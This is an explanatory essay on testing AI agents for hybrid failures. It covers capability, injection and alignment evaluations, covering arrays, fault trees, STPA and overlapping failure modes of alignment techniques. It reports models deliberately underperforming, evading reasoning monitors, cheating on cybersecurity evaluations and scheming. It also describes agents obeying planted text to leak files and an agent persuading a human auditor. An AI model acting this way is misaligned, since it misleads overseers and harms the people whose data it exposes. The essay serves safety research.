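The score on a capability evaluation depends on the model's honesty as well as its skill. If the model deliberately underperforms, the score is too low. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this, the model could evade monitors that read its reasoning. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cybersecurity capability evaluations.

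Tests of a model's ability also depend on the model being well aligned. According to OpenAI, in the test that led to the July incident, AISI told the agents to break into three connected simulated environments and listed the networks they could attack and several systems they could not. Because the filters were off and the agents had internet access, only the model's own conduct could keep the attack inside the simulation.

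Injection tests usually record whether the model obeyed the planted text. They leave out the agent's permissions, which made the AgentCore break-in so serious. A low rate of successful attacks can also reflect an agent's lack of skill rather than its resistance to planted text. In WASP, a benchmark described by Li and colleagues, attacks on web agents partly succeeded in up to 86 per cent of cases, but the agents were often not capable enough to finish them. Its creators call this "security by incompetence". A more skilful model would lose that protection even if it were no more likely to obey planted text.

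Tests of a model's tendencies are just as sensitive to their conditions. In one study of scheming that Li and colleagues summarise, removing one tool cut the rate from 59 per cent to 3 per cent, while hostile prompts could reliably induce scheming. An alignment team that tests with friendly users and few tools may report a low rate that is accurate for those conditions but would poorly predict how the same model behaves when a criminal uses it, or when a company gives it every available tool. Anthropic's audit is a partial exception because it includes users with bad intentions.

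A developer can rely on one team to check these assumptions for another only if both teams test the same system, and often they don't. For example, the capability team may leave it to the alignment team to find out whether the model can be trusted. But OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the model without the filters it uses in production, and the alignment results may come from yet another setup. Good behaviour during monitored coding work is weak evidence that a model will behave well in a cyberattack exercise without filters and with internet access.

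### The case for separate tests

Dividing the tests by source is still useful because attacks and accidents need different methods. A malicious user or the author of an injection adapts to the defence, so the tester needs threat modelling, which means working out who would attack, what they want and what they would try next. Faults that don't adapt, such as a misread instruction or a wrong setting, are the subject of quality assurance, which is mostly about how often they occur in normal use and how bad the results are.

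Misuse and accidents also need different measurements. Testing for misuse requires measuring the worst result an attacker can get by trying repeatedly, while testing for accidents requires measuring the average result for an innocent user with one task to finish. A single team using a single score would probably get at least one of these measurements wrong.

The tests also need staff with different skills. A chemist can judge whether an answer would help someone make a weapon but may not know how to break into a network, and neither skill helps much in working out why a model disobeyed an instruction. AISI publishes its work on biological models under a "Chem-Bio" heading and its September simulation under "Red Team".

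Separate tests also make causes easier to identify. Ding and colleagues could attribute Sonnet's failures to the planner's small steps because they changed only the instructions. If they had also added a malicious user and a broken permission setting, they would have found more harm but had more difficulty explaining it. Li and colleagues' rankings also support separate tests, since they suggest that resistance to misuse doesn't predict resistance to injection and that a developer therefore can't save money by testing only one.

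These are good reasons for having specialised teams and many tests that vary one source, but weaker reasons for having no other kinds of test. A developer can test what happens when a model with dangerous knowledge reads a planted email without turning its chemists into network engineers. The division also leaves no team responsible for pressures that affect every developer, because these are neither attackers to model nor faults in one product.

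Specialists can also pass their findings to one another, as AISI's work shows. Its July test was meant to measure ability but revealed an alignment problem. Two months later, its red team reported a simulation of much the same behaviour in another company's model. In that case, the connection between the two disciplines came from an incident that had already involved real people.

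## Which test designs could find hybrid failures?

If separate safeguards were enough for mixed cases, separate tests would be enough too. Shah and colleagues take roughly this view of safeguards in DeepMind's safety plan. They would deal with a misaligned model and a malicious user who helps it mainly by combining the monitoring meant for misaligned models with the access restrictions meant for malicious users.

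Testing each cause separately works when a harm needs both causes and a safeguard reliably blocks one of them. For example, a developer who closes every route an agent could use to send data out doesn't need to know how often planted text would lead the agent to try.

A safeguard against one cause won't prevent a hybrid failure if it works only when the other cause is absent. For example, a misaligned model that underperforms in capability tests could lead its developer to leave off the safeguards against misuse. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about catastrophes: blocking an essential step reduces the risk from one pathway, but an analyst must also look for other routes and for weaknesses that several safeguards share.

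A developer can check for hybrid failures by testing each safeguard against one cause while another cause is present. Shah and colleagues recommend giving red teams advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker may put in much more effort. They also suggest keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups don't share blind spots. A developer could also give the red team a model trained to side with the attacker.

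### How much can separate tests miss?

The rates in this example are invented. An agent causes harm in 0.1 per cent of runs when nothing is wrong. Planted text alone raises the rate to 1 per cent, and so does switching off the live monitor alone. Both faults together raise it to 30 per cent.

Each fault alone adds 0.9 percentage points. A developer who tests them separately and adds the effects will predict a combined rate of 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.9 per cent. A more cautious developer might notice that each fault multiplied the rate by ten and predict 10 per cent, which is a third of the true rate. Statisticians call the gap between the true rate and the sum of the separate effects an interaction. Here the interaction is 28.1 percentage points, and testing one fault at a time cannot measure it.

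How much this matters depends on how often the faults coincide. If each fault occurs independently in 5 per cent of runs, both occur in one run out of 400, and those runs cause about 29 per cent of the harm. If half of the runs with one fault also have the other, perhaps because a rushed company neglects both, the runs with both faults cause 84 per cent of the harm.

### Covering combinations with few tests

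Testing every combination of factors soon requires many runs. An agent's user may be innocent or malicious, and the material it reads may or may not contain planted instructions. The model may be ordinary or misaligned, the network sealed or open, and the live monitor on or off. These five factors give 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

Combinatorial testing reduces the number with a covering array, a set of tests in which every combination of settings for any two factors appears at least once. Six tests are enough for these five factors:

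| Test | User | Planted text | Model | Network | Live monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Innocent | None | Ordinary | Sealed | On |
| 2 | Malicious | None | Ordinary | Open | Off |
| 3 | Malicious | Present | Ordinary | Sealed | Off |
| 4 | Malicious | Present | Misaligned | Sealed | On |
| 5 | Innocent | Present | Misaligned | Open | On |
| 6 | Innocent | None | Misaligned | Open | Off |

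For any two columns, each of the four pairings of settings appears in at least one row. The testers would need a model trained to misbehave, since they can't switch misalignment on in the model they plan to release.

The evidence for this method comes from ordinary software. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that in the US standards institute's studies from 1999 to 2004, one or two factors caused most failures, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. A two-factor fault might appear only when a program receives both an altitude of zero and a volume below 2.2. NIST's *Our Research Program* says that six or fewer factors caused all or nearly all failures across thousands of reports. The Engineer's *NIST updates debugging software* says that two interacting variables trigger 70 to 95 per cent of software failures, though that range probably includes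 single-cause failures.

NIST therefore recommends going beyond pairs. In several studies, tests that covered every combination of four to six factors found all the faults that exhaustive testing found, although NIST says this doesn't guarantee finding every defect. For the five factors above, covering every combination of three takes 10 tests, and every combination of four takes 16, half the full set.

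The six tests show why covering every pair of conditions may not be enough. The office worker had an innocent purpose and an ordinary model, and her files leaked because the text was planted, a route out was open and nobody was checking. No row combines those three conditions. A tester could swap the column headings to include them, but would then miss a different set of three.

One risky setting can also prevent another from being tested. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, Claude models that refused openly harmful requests almost always did so at the first step. In tests 3 and 4, the agent might refuse the malicious user before it reads the planted text. The table would then list the combination of malicious user and planted text as covered, even though the run had not tested it. Testers should therefore record whether each factor took effect and replace the runs in which one didn't.

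### Does the method carry over to AI models?

Combinatorial testing assumes that most failures involve only a few interacting factors, and NIST's evidence for this predates today's AI models. According to *TestifAI* (2026), researchers have used it on neural networks mainly to produce varied inputs, without modelling how the variations interact.

Wan and Wang's *M3-Test* (2026) is a more direct check. They gave four models 1,500 questions about pictures and degraded the picture, the wording of the question, or both. They applied five kinds of change to the pictures and five to the wording, each at four strengths, which gave 40 single changes and 400 combinations. One model correctly answered "black" when only the picture was slightly blurred or only the question contained misread characters, but answered "brown" when both were true.

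The two models from the Qwen family failed under at least one combination on 26 to 29 per cent of the questions that they had answered correctly through all 40 single changes. Yet they failed fewer than 0.6 per cent of the combined tests on those questions, so an average would have hidden the problem. Part of the difference between single and combined changes must come from having 400 chances to fail instead of 40. Random variation explains little of it, because when Wan and Wang repeated the tests, about 90 per cent of the failures recurred and fewer than 1 per cent of comparable passes became failures.

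Covering arrays did worse than simpler methods. With 25 extra tests per question, arrays that covered every pair of settings found 53 to 57 per cent of the affected questions for the Qwen models. Starting with the strongest changes found 65 to 68 per cent, and starting with the combinations that had most often made other models fail found about 80 per cent. The failures tended to need a specific combination of four factors (the change to the picture, its strength, the change to the question and its strength), so covering every pair was a poor way to find them.

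The models had at most eight billion parameters, and the experiment involved no agents or attackers. But a developer with records of earlier incidents could reasonably start by testing the combinations that caused them, such as an impossible task and an open network, and then use the rest of the budget for a covering array. Past failures are a poor guide to new kinds of failure, but the array guarantees at least some coverage of those.

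### How many runs does each combination need?

Unlike most conventional software, an agent given the same input may behave well in one run and badly in the next, so each row of the table needs many runs. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a rate of 1 per cent, this falls below 5 per cent after 299 runs. A tester therefore needs about 300 clean runs to claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to claim the same for 0.1 per cent.

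At 300 runs each, the six tests need 1,800 runs and the full set of 32 needs 9,600. In AISI's December test of a simulated company network, a typical successful run by the newest model cost $168. At that price, the six tests would cost about $300,000 and the full set about $1.6 million. Simpler tasks would cost far less, but even a short list of combinations becomes expensive when each run takes an agent many hours.

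Finding a strong interaction takes far fewer runs than ruling out a weak one. At the invented rate of 30 per cent, nine runs have a 96 per cent chance of producing at least one failure. A developer could search for the worst combinations by running all 32 nine times each, 288 runs in total, and using the rest of the budget on those that looked suspicious. Nine clean runs would not be enough to certify a combination, because they would show only that its failure rate was probably below about 28 per cent.

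These figures also hold only if the runs are independent and conditions stay the same. Three hundred clean runs with one planted message are weak evidence of how the system will handle a different one, especially one written by someone who has seen the first fail.

### Working backwards from the harm with a fault tree

A covering array treats all factors alike, and testers still have to choose which factors to include. Safety engineers have methods that start with the harm and work backwards to its causes.

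One design that could find hybrid failures is fault tree analysis, which nuclear engineers use to trace how a whole system could fail. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) describes the parts of a fault tree. The top event is the failure itself. Below it are the events that could cause it, down to basic events, which the analyst does not break down further. An AND gate requires every event beneath it to happen, while an OR gate requires only one.

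For an agent that sends confidential data outside its organisation, the top event could sit above an AND gate with three inputs:

1. The agent tries to send the data. It may obey planted text, comply with a malicious user, pursue an aim of its own or pick the wrong address by mistake.
2. A route out of the organisation is open.
3. Nothing stops the transfer, because there is no check or because the check wrongly approves it.

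The alternatives within the first and third inputs sit under OR gates. The analyst can then list the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest sets of basic events that are enough to cause the harm. Here, each cut set contains a reason to send the data, an open route and a way for the check to fail. Four reasons and two ways for the check to fail give eight cut sets to test.

In this tree, misuse, misalignment and mistakes matter only at the first input, where they are alternatives. The open route appears in all eight cut sets, so closing it prevents the harm whatever the source. DeepMind's advice works well in this situation, and the tree helps a developer find it. Adding more detail would also reveal the hybrids. For example, "Obeys planted text" can be expanded into an AND gate, because someone has to plant the text and the agent has to follow it.

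Analysts can also use a fault tree to estimate the probability of a leak. In an invented example, the chance is 1 per cent for an attempt, 10 per cent for an open route and 10 per cent for a failed check. If these events are independent, a leak would occur in one run in 10,000. But if whatever misled the agent also misleads the check, the check will stop nothing and the rate rises to one in 1,000. Analysts who multiplied the figures without testing for such a shared cause would then underestimate the risk.

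Reliable figures are hard to obtain. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that experts on catastrophic AI risk disagree about the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers. A fault tree also contains only the events its author thought of. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), fault trees handle broken components well but are less suited to the unsafe interactions and inadequate control behind most accidents in complex software.

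### Asking when a safe command becomes unsafe

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's work on accidents, addresses those interactions. The analyst asks which commands keep a system safe and when each would become dangerous, rather than what could break. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applies the method to almost the same hazard, an AI company's internal agent sending sensitive code to outsiders.

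The analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. In Mylius's case, the diagram includes the agent, the software that assigns its work, two monitoring models, a human auditor and a team that can shut the agent down. The analyst then considers four ways each command could become unsafe and works out why each might happen.

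The table applies the four questions to the office worker's agent and her company's security team.

| How the command becomes unsafe | The agent sends a message | The security team shuts the agent down |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | No danger of a leak | The agent continues to send files |
| Somebody gives it in the wrong circumstances | The message takes a confidential file to a stranger | A false alarm makes the team slower to act next time |
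| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The message leaves before anyone approves it | The shutdown comes after the files have gone |
| It lasts for the wrong time | A shared link stays open after the task | The agent restarts before anyone has found the cause |

The same command can be right or wrong depending on the circumstances. Sending a contract to a client is part of the agent's job, and the software works the same way when the recipient is a thief. A fault tree can include this case, but an analyst looking for broken parts may never think of it.

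Several of the scenarios Mylius found are hybrid. In one, the security team detects an attempt to steal code but delays the shutdown because of competitive pressure to finish important research. The team believes closer monitoring will be enough, and the security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers. The loss requires both a misaligned agent and a structural cause. In another scenario, the agent persuades the human auditor to approve suspicious work, which requires both a channel for persuasion and an auditor who is open to it.

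Mylius compared these results with a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. STPA identified several causes that the sketch did not state explicitly. The sketch wasn't meant to be exhaustive, so the comparison doesn't show that a company's own experts would have missed those causes. The deployment was also hypothetical, and Mylius recommends trying STPA on a real system with information from its developers.

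He doesn't report how long the analysis took, but he cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects whose repair would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a small effort compared with thousands of long agent runs. But the pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services, and it is easier to find the cause of an incident that has already happened than to predict a new one.

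### From hazards to enforceable rules

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, also turn the hazards they find into rules that software can enforce. Their example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues, even though nobody attacked it and every tool worked.

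Doshi and colleagues started with what each affected person would value. The user wants privacy and the user's colleagues want prompt notice, so the possible losses are a leak and a late message. For each loss, they wrote a requirement and then a precise rule. No email may contain details that are private from its recipient unless the user has agreed, and every participant must be sent a message after each change. Separate software would check every tool call against these rules, so that safety doesn't depend on the agent following them.

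They then built a formal model of the agent and its tools in Alloy, a program that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found a sequence that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still move a meeting and tell the participants. This check covers anything the language model might choose to do within the modelled steps, so it doesn't need 300 runs for each combination.

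The guarantee applies only to that formal model. It also depends on somebody supplying correct labels for private data and trustworthy tools. Doshi and colleagues call the results preliminary and have not yet built the software that would enforce the rules on a working agent. They accept that the agent will have less autonomy, and they restrict the approach to agents with a narrow task because precise rules are difficult to write for an agent that might do anything.

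Other published applications are more general. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) offers a guideline for applying STPA to the development and operation of AI systems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides a table of prompts to help analysts find AI-related causes. These causes include an AI system that obeys commands only when they don't interfere with its own goals, and a regulator that sets no safety limits because the technology moves too fast.

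To keep their first version simple, Barrett and colleagues left out malicious people, interactions among several AI agents, and effects that pass from one system to another. This excludes many of the hybrid failures discussed so far, including the office worker's email. STPA itself doesn't require these exclusions, and Barrett and colleagues say later work should cover systems under attack, among others. They also say they know of no hazard analysis method that can guarantee finding every hazard.

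Analysts can also combine methods. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) traces chains of causes forwards from what a system can do and backwards from the harm, which should catch some routes to harm that either direction alone would miss. Even so, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modelling for the most advanced AI as "nascent" compared with practice in other safety-critical industries.

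Mylius hopes that language models can do part of an STPA analysis, because the method divides the work into small, traceable steps. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to such a tool and found hazards in it. One is another case of planted text, in which someone tampers with the system description to steer the safety team's analysis.

### What can testers do about structural causes?

Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan, partly because each risk often needs its own approach and new norms or institutions. Testers cannot recreate competition between companies in a laboratory, but competition can contribute to an accident at a company only by changing something inside it. It may shorten reviews, lead rivals to use the same supplier or reduce supervision, and testers can vary all of these.

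To test how time pressure affects reviews, a developer could hide known faults, such as an open internet connection, in a batch of test environments and randomly give some reviewers an hour and others a day. In a hypothetical case where the one-hour group missed 40 per cent of the faults and the one-day group missed 5 per cent, reviewers with less time would miss eight times as many. The developer could then use these results, along with the rate at which an open connection leads to a break-in, to estimate the harm that the shorter review would cause.

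A test supplier could, with permission from its customers' managers, put the same harmless fault into every customer's environment and see who reports it. If four customers each miss half of such faults for unrelated reasons, all four would miss the same fault in one trial out of 16 on average. If they all miss it much more often, the customers are probably relying on the same assumption, perhaps that the supplier has already checked. Such a drill might have revealed the weakness behind the Irregular incidents before a model exposed it.

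Supervision is the easiest to vary, because the live monitor is already one of the factors in the covering array. Human supervision needs a different experiment. Doshi and colleagues note that people who receive too many confirmation requests get used to them and stop paying attention. A tester could vary how many requests reviewers receive in an hour, include a harmful one, and record how often they approve it.

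A developer could also base a drill on Mylius's scenario of the delayed shutdown. It could stage an apparent theft of code shortly before a deadline and again in a quiet week, and compare how long the security team takes to stop the agent each time. Mylius suggests that governments could use such scenarios for their own exercises if companies shared them.

All of these experiments measure what happens when a company takes less care, but none can show that competition caused it to do so. That requires records from real work, such as the hours spent on reviews before a rival's launch compared with other times. An experiment at one company also can't show whether a company that replaced it would behave the same way, which is the question behind the 2019 counterfactual. But a developer doesn't need to settle that question to learn that its one-hour review misses open connections.

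### Do alignment techniques fail in the same conditions?

Techniques for making the models themselves safe can also share weaknesses. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine whether seven of these techniques fail under the same conditions.

Dung and Mai compare the techniques against seven conditions that may arise: developers are unwilling to make the sacrifices safety requires; AI capabilities become extreme or rise suddenly; a model learns to deceive early in training; AI systems collude with one another; fine-tuning produces emergent misalignment; checking an answer is about as hard as producing it; and a model dangerously applies what it learned from safety training to a new situation.

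| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another model rates the answers against written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
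| Representation engineering | Researchers alter a model's internal activity | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but has no goals to pursue | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easy ones for weaker models, which then learn from the combined result | 2 |

The first three techniques share five failure conditions, so using all three adds less protection than their number suggests. Debate and representation engineering share only one, the dangerous response to new situations. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on using those two together, although nobody yet knows how well debate works in practice.

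The authors based the counts on their own judgement and describe the analysis as exploratory. One likely condition could matter more than five unlikely ones. The text and table also seem inconsistent on iterated amplification, which may be prone to deception and collusion according to the text but is marked as prone to neither in the table.

Experiments could replace some of these judgements. Researchers can already produce emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on bad advice. They could do this to models trained with different protective techniques, alone and in pairs, and measure how often the techniques fail together. The same approach could work for collusion, but not for a sudden jump in capability, which nobody can yet create on demand.

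The techniques that share the fewest failure conditions with the others tend to sacrifice the most capability or need the most human work. Scientist AI would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs a person to divide up every task. Dung and Mai think private developers are unlikely to accept these drawbacks because they would fall behind their rivals, and suggest that publicly funded projects might. If they are right, competition pushes developers towards safeguards that are easier to adopt but fail in the same conditions, and a developer that tests each safeguard alone will not discover this overlap.
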